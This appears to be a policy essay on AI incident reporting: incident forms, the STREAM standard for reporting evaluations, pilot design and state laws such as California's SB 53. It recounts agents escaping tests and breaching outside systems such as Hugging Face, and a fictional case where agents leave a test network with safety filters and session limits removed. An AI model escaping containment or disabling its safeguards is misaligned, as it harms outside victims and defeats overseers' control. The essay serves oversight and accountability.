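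How long to keep records depends partly on the cost of storage, since the logs are enormous. But if Anthropic had deleted its logs after 60 days, it could not have found its April incidents when it looked in late July. OpenAI's review went back to November 2025, which suggests that developers should keep at least the network logs for a year or more.

Better attribution, which GovAI also recommends, would help a victim such as Hugging Face trace an attack to the agent responsible. An agent could carry an identifier that its developer can match to a test run. But a capable agent might remove the identifier, so the developer would also need its own record of outgoing connections to compare with a victim's logs.

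The incident form should include the evidence for attribution and the developer's confidence in it. It should also list the accounts and network addresses the agent used, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. The developer should send this list quickly to possible victims, even if it does not publish the list.

### What a reader needs to judge an evaluation

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Twenty-three experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies advised on it. The standard has 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement and a fuller one. The table gives simplified versions of the most important criteria.

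| What the reader needs | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Number of questions or tasks; answer format; one example with an answer | How testers chose any subset; whether the example is typical |
| Model and safeguards | Versions tested; which safeguards were on; whether testers tried to get round them | How the tested version compares with the released one; how hard testers tried |
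| Tools and effort | Prompting methods, tools and supporting software | Detailed methods, including limits on time or output |
| Attempts and uncertainty | Summary score with a confidence interval or similar measure | Number of runs behind the score |
| Human baseline | Number of people, their qualifications and scores | How testers recruited them; uncertainty in their scores |
| Threshold for concern | Whether the result could be strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability | Which scores would count, why, and whether testers decided this beforehand |

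A hypothetical result in the standard shows why test conditions matter. A model averages 47.3% on a test under ordinary conditions. With better supporting software it averages 52.6%, and with more time and the best of five attempts it reaches 63.7%. If the developer had set 60% as its threshold for concern, it could report a score below or above that threshold using the same model and questions.

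A score is hard to interpret without a comparison, and human experts are often the most useful one. A score of 63.7% could be far above or far below what a trained virologist achieves. The report should also define "expert", since a doctorate in biochemistry may not help someone solve a practical problem in virology.

McCaslin and colleagues count only information in the model report itself, so that readers don't have to assemble the evidence themselves. A developer gets no credit, for example, for a human baseline that appears in someone else's paper. A developer may withhold hazardous or commercially sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report.

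STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not safety. A developer could get full marks for clearly describing a poor test, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the scores to decide whether a model is safe.

The first version of the standard applies only to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Reports on trials with human participants and open-ended attempts to misuse a model need additional information. McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise the standard and think extending it to subjects such as hacking would be fairly simple. They also cite two other 2025 proposals that fill some of the gaps. "Audit Cards" record what resources evaluators had and who reviewed their work, and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes a benchmark's known limitations.

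STREAM already requires reports on agent tests to describe the tools, the environment and what counts as success. An incident report needs nearly the same information if an agent escapes. Developers could write this description once, before the test, and attach it to either report. They would have less opportunity to adjust the account of the test after seeing what happened.

### How published system cards scored

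In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to score three reports from spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Counting the best example of each criterion from any report, the developers at least partly met 16 of 23 and fully met eight. Much of the missing information was therefore the kind a competitor had already published.

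One such gap was the human baseline. Google showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models, but did not compare it with people. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other papers and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors the model. Even so, readers of Google's chart could not have known that the model was near expert level.

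The o3 report shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version that requires every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Even before that recommendation, OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might have reached its limit.

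None of the three reports included an example test question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine into an overall judgment. Unless a developer states which results would change its conclusion, it can find a reason why a high score is not alarming.

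These scores are a baseline rather than a measure of compliance, because the developers wrote their reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues had helped write the standard, and their scoring involved judgment, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

### One near miss, reported twice

Northfield, a fictional developer, is testing whether agents can repair faulty software. On 2 March 2027 it discovers that an agent has left the test environment and entered another company's server. The agent could have altered software that thousands of people download, but it changed nothing. Northfield sends a notice on 4 March, within 72 hours of the discovery, and a full report 30 days later.

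| Field | Notice, 4 March | Full report, 3 April | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | One agent entered an outside server | Three agents did so, in separate test runs | Public |
| Actual harm | None known | None; the server's logs show no changes | Public |
| Possible harm | Altered software reaching customers | Same | Public |
| First known event | 2 March, 02:10 | 11 February, 23:30 | Public |
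| First alert | 2 March, 09:40 | 12 February, 00:15; an engineer closed it as a false alarm | Public, without the engineer's name |
| Staff understood the event | 2 March, 09:40 | Same | Public |
| Containment | 2 March, 10:05 | Same | Public |
| Model | Unreleased model, version 17 | Version 17 in two runs, version 15 in one | Type public; versions confidential |
| Test conditions | Supposedly offline network | A software update had reopened one connection | Summary public; network plan confidential |
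| Way in | Default password on the server | Same; the owner changed it on 3 March | Confidential until fixed |
| Instructions and incentives | "Repair the programs"; scoring rule to follow | Points only for passing every check; no rule against using outside systems | Summary public; full prompts confidential |
| Safeguards off | Filter against hacking requests | Filter, plus the limit on session length | Public; method of removal confidential |
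| Notice to those affected | Server's owner, 3 March | Owner also informed of the earlier entries, 20 March | Dates public; name confidential unless the owner agrees |
| Similar events | Search under way | 41,000 runs since December searched; two earlier entries found | Public |
| Attribution | Network log matches the server's log | Matches for all three runs | Confidential; shared with the owner |
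| Records kept | Logs and a copy of the model, secured 2 March | Full inventory; Northfield will keep the records for two years | Existence and end date public; records confidential |
| Cause | Unknown | Open connection; weak handling of alerts | Public |
| Fixes and restart | Tests stopped | An outside reviewer must check the network first | Public |
| Still unknown | Number of runs; cause | Why the agents looked for an outside server | Public |

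The notice was written in good faith but was wrong about when the problem began and how many agents were involved. The later version should keep the original answers visible, so that readers can see what Northfield believed in the first few days. Arnold and Llerena support this two-step approach when a detailed early report would get in the way of containing the incident.

Reporting the times separately also prevents a misleading answer. Northfield's monitoring raised an alert 45 minutes after the first entry, so the company could truthfully have claimed that detection took less than an hour, even though its staff did not understand the problem for more than 18 days.

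The confidential answers could help an attacker, identify a victim or reveal Northfield's research. The dismissed alert is public because embarrassment is not a good enough reason for secrecy, and because other developers could check whether they dismiss similar alerts. Northfield could follow STREAM and have an independent body read the confidential parts and confirm that the public summary is fair.

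The full version need not go to a single office. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to have good security, technical skill, independence and the authority to act, and suggest different agencies could receive different information. In this case, a cybersecurity agency would need the network plan. Other developers could receive the test conditions and the cause without the model's details.

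### The cost of fixing the form too early

Perset and colleagues argue that governments should agree on a common form before they set up reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be costly and inefficient. If two countries classify the causes of incidents differently for five years, for example, someone has to reread all the old reports before anyone can compare them.

The OECD published its form only 16 months before the Hugging Face breach, but the form already lacks fields for the facts that mattered most in that case. Its field for interactions between AI systems has a checkbox and a short answer, which would leave little room to describe hundreds of agents exchanging tens of thousands of messages. A government that had written the form into law might need new legislation to change it. Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency limited power to revise the requirements,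 partly because some kinds of event become less important to report once people understand them.

Specific questions can become outdated sooner than vague ones. McCaslin and colleagues avoided vague questions, such as how developers built a test, because a company can answer them without saying much. They preferred specific ones, such as whether anyone independently checked the answer key. That works well for exam-style tests, but a test of agents may have an automated scorer and no answer key.

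A free-text field can capture what the fixed fields miss, but someone has to read it. At half an hour each, 1,000 reports a year would take one person about three months. If the rules covered every minor breach of instructions and produced 100,000 reports, reading them would take about 25 people all year. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that broad or ambiguous requirements can overwhelm a system with inconsistent, low-quality data. They also note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million in 2024. An AI model could help sort the reports, but it might file a new kind of failure under a familiar heading, so people should still read a sample.

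The people who read the reports also need a way to change the form. If several unrelated reports describe the same unfamiliar behaviour in free text, the agency could add a field for it and give the form a new version number. A trial could show how often the form needs to change.

Dates, model versions, test conditions, safeguards and preserved records can safely be standardized early because they are useful regardless of how an AI system fails. Categories of cause are much more likely to change. An investigator can reclassify an incident years later if the developer kept the logs and described the test, but would have little evidence to reconsider if the report contained only a ticked box marked "human error".

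## How could a reporting standard be piloted and then made mandatory?

A pilot is a time-limited trial of a reporting scheme, with measures of success set beforehand. American developers can already report control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA, but The Vanguard USA's account of that channel mentions no measure of success or date for judging it. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a second channel for developers to flag breaches and other incidents. Officials could turn either channel into a pilot by settling a few questions before many reports come in.

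### Setting up the trial

The plan that follows uses invented dates and targets. It starts on 1 March 2027 and runs for a year.

The organisers invite every frontier developer and publish the names of those that decline. If four accept, a three-month pilot might collect only 20 reports, too few to compare two versions of a form. This estimate is based on TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, in which a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of agents acting without authorisation in training or testing, all disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026. That is seven or eight a month, or about 90 a year. The rate may not last, because some of the accounts came from searches of old records, but his tally of all documented cases is over 80.

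The short version of the form has fields for the dates, model version, test conditions and safeguards, and a free-text box for the cause. The long version adds fixed categories of cause and a severity score. Two developers start with the short version and two with the long one, and all four switch on 1 September. The organisers can then compare each developer's short reports with its own long ones. If each developer used only one version, any difference between the reports might come from the developers rather than the form.

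Exercises using invented incidents can supply more evidence. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to set up a community of organisations concerned with AI incidents, which could hold tabletop exercises. If all four developers reported the same invented escape, the organisers would know the right answers and could see which questions people misread. But developers wouldn't fear a lawsuit over an invented incident, so the exercise couldn't test whether they would report a real one candidly.

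One office should receive all the reports and pass copies to whoever needs them. Experience in aviation suggests that this office should not be able to punish the people who report. A separate team, perhaps at a university, should judge the results, because the office's staff will want their own scheme to look successful.

The pilot should use the same deadline and legal protections as the planned rule. The SEC's guidance on cyberattacks set no deadline, so it was a poor test of a rule that did. If the pilot offers a safe harbour and the later rule does not, developers may stop reporting candidly when the pilot ends. They will consider their legal protections carefully before volunteering, since California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it legally responsible for attacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous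 OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Reporting ends on 29 February 2028. The evaluators publish their results by 30 April, and the agency decides by 1 June.

### What to count

The number of reports is a poor guide to whether a scheme is working, as aviation's experience shows. The measures in the table are better guides to whether the reports are useful. The targets are examples.

| Measure | How to count it | Target | How it can mislead |
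|---|---|---|---|
| Days from discovery to report | Median and slowest tenth | 90% of first notices within three days | Weak monitoring delays discovery without affecting the figure |
| Share of fields completed | Fields with a real answer after three days and after 30 | 90% of required fields by day 30 | "Unknown" can pass as an answer |
| Agreement on severity | Two outside readers score each report separately | Kappa of at least 0.6 | Readers often agree by chance when most events are minor |
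| Staff hours per report | Hours spent writing, separate from hours spent investigating | Under ten hours of writing | Large companies have specialists |
| Share of outside discoveries already reported | Events that outsiders found and the developer had reported earlier, divided by all events that outsiders found | 80% | Outsiders seldom find events that stay inside a company |

The evaluators should also publish the time from event to discovery, since the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

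Kappa is a standard measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two readers sort 100 reports into serious and minor. Both call the same ten serious and the same 70 minor, and they disagree about the other 20, with each reader calling ten of those serious. They agree on 80% of the reports, but because each reader calls 20% serious, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% by chance. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The readers agree much less about what "serious" means than the 80% figure suggests.

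Officials may use severity scores to decide which reports to read first. NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend severity scoring in their October practices, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A pilot could test whether outside reviewers give the same scores as one another and as the reporting company.

With small changes, the measures also suit evaluation reports. The evaluators would count the days from a model's first wide use inside the company, and the two readers would judge whether the published evidence supports the developer's conclusion.

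### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

Two lists of AI incidents can be used to estimate the total number of incidents, based on how many appear on both. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose developers report 20 events during the pilot. Outsiders, such as victims and journalists, find ten, and four of those are also among the developers' 20. The developers therefore reported four of the ten events that outsiders found, or 40%. If they reported 40% of all events, their 20 reports imply a total of 50:

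20 × 10 / 4 = 50.

The two lists together contain 20 + 10 − 4 = 26 different events, so the estimate implies that 24 more appear on neither list.

The overlap is so small that the estimate is sensitive to small changes. It would be 67 if the lists had shared three events and 40 if they had shared five. The 40% figure could plausibly be anything from about 12% to 74%.

More data would reduce that uncertainty but would not fix the larger problem. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that an event on one list is no more or less likely to appear on the other. AI incidents break this assumption in several ways.

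Conspicuous events are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there were 100 events, 25 that reached another organisation and 75 that stayed inside a developer's systems. Developers report ten of the 25 and ten of the 75. Outsiders find ten of the 25, including four that developers reported, and none of the 75. As before, developers report 20 events, outsiders find 10, and 4 appear in both counts, so the estimate is again 50. That is half the true number, because outsiders had no chance of finding most of the events.

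The lists also influence each other. A developer may report an event only because a victim has announced it. If that happened with two of the outsiders' discoveries, the developers' list would grow to 22 and the overlap to six, and the estimate would fall to 37, even though the number of events had not changed. If outsiders instead left out two events that developers had already reported, their list would shrink to eight and the overlap to two, and the estimate would rise to 20 × 8 / 2 = 80.

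The organisers can partly fix this by dating every entry and counting an overlap only if the developer reported first. They can also estimate the two kinds of event separately. For events that reached another organisation, the example correctly gives 10 × 10 / 4 = 25. Events that stayed inside a company appear on no outside list, so the organisers can't estimate their number. Saying so is better than publishing 50 as if it covered every event.

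Existing lists would not work well as the outside list. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, while the OECD's monitor recorded over 300 a month in the months to early 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Both cover AI failures of every kind, and a list that depends on press coverage will include events that journalists learned about from developers. TechRadar's tally of over 80 also starts from the developers' own disclosures.

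A better list would come from records that neither the developer nor its agents control. A TechRadar article recommends that organisations rely on logs created by their own systems and treat an agent's account of itself as an unverified claim. A pilot could pay a sample of cloud and software companies to search such logs for visits from AI agents. The companies would need a way to recognise the agents, which is another reason for the better attribution that GovAI wants.

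### Few firms, and the careful ones first

Only a handful of companies qualify as frontier developers, and those that volunteer will probably be the ones with the least to hide. Suppose five qualify, and two careful ones join the pilot. If those two report events within two days of discovery and the other three would take 20, the pilot will measure an average delay of two days when the industry average would be nearly 13. No statistical adjustment can work out the other three companies' delays from data on the two that joined.

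A pilot's failures are better evidence about the rest of the industry than its successes. If careful, well-staffed companies cannot answer a question after 30 days, other companies probably can't either, so the question needs changing. If they answer it easily, the question is answerable, but other companies may still struggle with it. A report that takes ten hours at a company with a dedicated incident team may also take much longer at a company without one.

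To recruit reluctant developers to the pilot, the administration could ask every developer that signed the White House accord to take part, and could make participation a condition of some government contracts. That would bring in xAI, whose voluntary record is much weaker than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. It would also make the pilot less voluntary, but having a more representative group justifies that.

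The measure based on outside discoveries needs no cooperation from the developer, so evaluators can also use it on companies outside the pilot. If victims and journalists find ten events at those companies, the evaluators can check how many the companies had already made public. Comparing that share with the participants' share would give some idea of how unusual the volunteers are. The comparison would be rough because non-participants may have told an agency in confidence.

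A pilot confined to frontier developers also leaves out other sources of danger. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto research showing that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The paper also reports that half of downloaded AI agents are designed to operate in unconstrained environments. The developer of a downloadable model may have no logs of what it does on other people's machines, so a reporting form designed for OpenAI would be of little use for such models. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting for this reason, and it would need its own pilot with the people who run the agents.

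### Turning the results into a rule

The agency should publish in advance how it will respond to each possible result. Otherwise, everyone can argue afterward that the figures support what they already wanted. The table gives examples.

| Result of the pilot | What follows |
|---|---|
| Developers complete a field in at least 90% of reports | The field becomes compulsory at once |
| They often leave a field blank because they do not know the answer yet | The field moves from the first notice to the later report |
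| Readers disagree about severity | The rule drops the score and requires the underlying facts |
| Writing a report takes more than ten hours | The agency shortens the form before extending it to smaller companies |
| Developers had reported few of the events that outsiders found | The duty goes ahead, and officials gain power to inspect logs |

Organisers are most likely to get the last row wrong. A bad score on outside discoveries is a reason to make reporting mandatory, whereas bad scores on the other measures only call for changes to the form. If a low reporting rate could cancel the mandate, developers could avoid it by reporting little. Organisers should therefore use a pilot mainly to decide what developers must report, rather than whether they must report at all.

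A reporting standard can be phased in by company and by item. The largest developers would start by reporting dates, model versions and test conditions, then add a full account of each incident's cause a year later. Smaller developers would follow. California's legislature seems to have expected something like this, because it noted in SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, that smaller developers' models might need further legislation later. According to the text at Counsel Stack, the act also encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier. Those optional reports could serve as a trial for smaller companies.

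California's emissions law, SB 253, also phases in reporting by item, but its first deadline was set before the rules were final, which is a common fault. In June 2026 the state's air regulator announced that it would postpone that deadline from 10 August to 10 November while it settled the details, according to Mondaq's *CARB Defers Initial SB 253 GHG Emissions Reporting Deadline*. Testing the reporting form before setting the date leaves a regulator with less to settle afterwards.

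The agency also needs the limited power to revise the form that Arnold and Llerena propose. It might add, drop or reword questions after a short public comment period, but only the legislature could change who must report or how large the fines are.

### What happens if nobody decides?

A pilot needs an expiry date, and the law has to specify what happens on that date. Reporting could become entirely optional again unless someone passes a rule requiring it, or it could become mandatory unless someone acts to stop it.

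What happens by default when a pilot expires matters because legislatures often fail to act. Suppose there is a 30% chance that lawmakers pass any AI reporting bill in a given year, whether it would create a duty or repeal one. If the pilot simply ends, there is a 70% chance of having no rule a year later, but if it automatically becomes mandatory, there is a 70% chance that the rule is still in force. Companies that oppose a rule benefit from inaction in the first case, but need lawmakers to pass a repeal in the second.

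What follows the pilot also affects how companies behave during it. If the pilot will simply lapse, developers may send unusually good reports to show that no rule is necessary, or stop trying once political pressure for a rule has faded. If a mandate will follow, they have good reason to practise and to point out bad questions. They also have reason to exaggerate the hours that reporting takes, so the evaluators should check those claims against a sample of time records.

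Hirst's *Saving Climate Disclosure* proposed that the SEC require climate disclosure but let a company opt out if its shareholders voted to allow it. Hirst preferred an opt-out to an opt-in because directors and managers are best placed to call a vote, and would do so whenever they thought shareholders wanted less disclosure. Similarly, if a pilot standard becomes mandatory by default when the pilot expires, it is up to AI developers to seek a change, and they have lobbyists and know when a rule is hurting them. The people an AI agent might harm are not organised in this way and may not know they are at risk.

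Hirst's choice of investors as the voters would not suit AI safety. He accepts that the best case for a strict mandate rests on benefits to people outside the disclosing company, but he expects those benefits to be small for climate reports because most large investors also hold shares in the other companies. People harmed by an AI agent may own no shares, and so would have no vote.

If a pilot automatically becomes mandatory when it ends, the main risk is that a bad reporting form becomes law because nobody stopped it. Limiting the automatic mandate to questions that met their targets in the pilot would reduce that risk. The legislature also has to authorise the mandate before the pilot begins. Without that authority, an agency could run a good pilot and still have to defend the resulting rule in court after years of preparation, as the SEC did with its climate rule.

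Once the rule is in force, its detailed questions could expire every three years unless the agency renews them, while the duty to report serious events would have no end date. Questions about kinds of models that no longer exist could then lapse without new legislation.

### California's trial in progress

California is already partly serving as a pilot, though nobody designed it as one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state as the test bed for governing frontier models. Ziosi and colleagues warn in a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report that early choices, such as which companies the law covers and how officials sort incident reports, will shape for years how the state manages risk.

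As a trial, SB 53 has big advantages over a voluntary pilot because every large frontier developer must take part and the body that receives the reports is already operating. But the act sets no targets and no deadline for deciding whether its incident reporting has succeeded. The closest it comes to an evaluation is to require, each year from 2027, an anonymised summary of incident reports from the Office of Emergency Services and a review by the Department of Technology of who is covered.

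The office could publish several of the measures above in its summary without naming companies, such as the median number of days to report and the share of questions that developers answered. Its portal accepts reports from the public as well as developers, which gives it the start of a second list. All of this depends on the office receiving reports, and it may have none to count in the first summary.

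California has moved faster than this schedule. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies published their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. According to CalMatters, it recommends broader incident reporting and cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Licensed outside organisations would also test developers' models and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report also recommends restoring whistleblower protection for contractors, which the California Assembly's analysis says legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025.

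None of the proposals is binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) justifies the proposals by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests. Mission Local notes that the best-known of these, the breach of Hugging Face, fell below the act's reporting threshold. So the evidence that persuaded the state came largely from outside its own reporting system. This is a serious weakness in SB 53's definition of an incident, although the law did give the state an office and a portal that it can now use more widely.

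The 48-hour deadline would be a good subject for a pilot. It is shorter than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and nobody has shown whether the extra day makes notices better or worse. Developers could write up the same invented incidents after 48 hours and after 72, and readers could compare the results before the legislature sets the deadline.

#### Illinois's delayed audits

Illinois has phased in its law by item, with annual audits starting in 2028, a year after the other duties. Because the statute sets the date, a developer that does nothing in 2027 will still face an audit. But the phase-in doesn't include a test, so what happens in 2027 won't change what the auditors check unless someone arranges to learn from it.

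California Governor Gavin Newsom's order requires the state to publish its criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to finish key work on a register of AI auditors by 1 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Illinois's audits begin a month after that. Developers could volunteer for a practice audit under California's criteria in the second half of 2027, so that Illinois could learn which parts of a safety framework an auditor can check.

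Practice audits could also reveal how independent auditors are. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers in order to keep working with them. The state's report suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies. If half of the practice audits used assigned auditors and half used auditors the companies had chosen, a large difference in how many faults they found would be evidence about auditors' independence, even with few companies.

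### Delay, capture and speed

People who want strong rules suspect that a pilot is a way to postpone them. Climate reporting supports the suspicion, since decades of voluntary reports led to a federal rule that has never taken effect. Fixing a decision date and making reporting mandatory by default when the pilot expires deals with much of this problem, but not with the trial year itself. If the Mitiga co-founder's count is typical, developers could have about 90 episodes in that year with no duty to report most of them. Developers should therefore have to report the worst events from the start, such as an agent taking over a hospital's computers, because the need to tell the authorities about these is clear without a trial.

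Large developers will strongly influence any form they help to test. They may favour questions that are easy to answer with their own systems but expensive for a new competitor. They also employ many of the people who understand the subject. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball is at OpenAI and Michael Chen is at California's Office of Emergency Services. The report says that they did the work before they moved, and such moves are normal in a small field. But Cuéllar, by then an Anthropic executive, welcomed the state's recommendations when they were published in November.

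Excluding the companies would produce a worse form. It is more practical to publish every change that a participant requests and to give the other users of the reports seats in the design group. Victims have the strongest claim to a seat. A writer in TechRadar complains that NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote their practices mainly for organisations that train and test agents, although about half of the disclosed episodes reached somebody else. He sells services to potential victims, so he has an interest in the point, but it is a good one. A company such as Hugging Face would know what information it needed in the first hour of an incident, and a developer might not think to include that on the form.

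The objection about speed is partly right. Every participant will probably replace its main model between March 2027 and June 2028, perhaps more than once. But the pilot mostly tests reporting, and a date, a saved log or a description of the test is useful whichever model is involved. Organisers can revise the questions most likely to become outdated halfway through, when the developers switch forms. A trial with 90 reports cannot show whether an agency could sort 9,000, and AI agents that work faster and in larger numbers might lead to that many. If the monthly count starts to rise steeply, the agency should be free to end the trial early and decide whether to make the standard mandatory using the evidence it has.

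### Starting with a thin mandate

The alternative is to require a little from everyone immediately and let companies volunteer the rest. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make a broader version of this case in *From Principles to Rules*. They recommend that regulators start mostly with high-level principles, watch closely how developers apply them, urgently build their own expertise and make the requirements more specific over time. Their reasons are that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that developers know most about safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public's, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed ones. They add that relying more on rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

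SB 53 resembles this approach, and people disagree about how well it works. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the act for leaving room for experiment and allowing rules to develop in response to demonstrated risks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Schuett and colleagues would presumably share some of that concern, because they recommend close oversight.

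Much of this disagreement conflates two kinds of thin mandate, those with few questions and those that cover few events. SB 53 is thin in both ways, and its narrow coverage of events caused the trouble in 2026. A mandate with a handful of questions and a broad list of events would have caught the Hugging Face breach with very little work for developers. At an hour each, 90 short notices a year would take all developers combined about 90 hours.

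A mandatory short notice would also remove the worst weakness of a voluntary pilot, which is that careless companies can stay out. Companies would file the notice for every listed event, and volunteers in the pilot would also test the longer form. Officials could compare each volunteer's full reports with its notices to see whether it was sending full reports only on events that made it look good.

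A mandate that requires little at first may never be expanded, because companies may treat the minimum as all that anyone can expect of them and legislators may feel that they have dealt with the subject. The usual remedy is to put the date for expanding the reporting form in the original law, as Illinois did with audits.

For incidents, a thin mandate to report basic facts looks better than a purely voluntary pilot. Incidents are already happening, one refusal would leave a large gap because so few companies are involved, and reporting basic facts needs little testing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's approach. It also observes that voluntary cooperation with the government's AI Security Institute does not guarantee that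 companies will disclose incidents.

Evaluation reports are better suited to a longer trial. Leading developers already publish them, and the difficult questions, such as what counts as a fair human baseline, have no settled answers that a legislature could write into law. A year-long trial in which several companies reported the same tests in the same format would do the public little harm, provided the companies had to publish something in the meantime.
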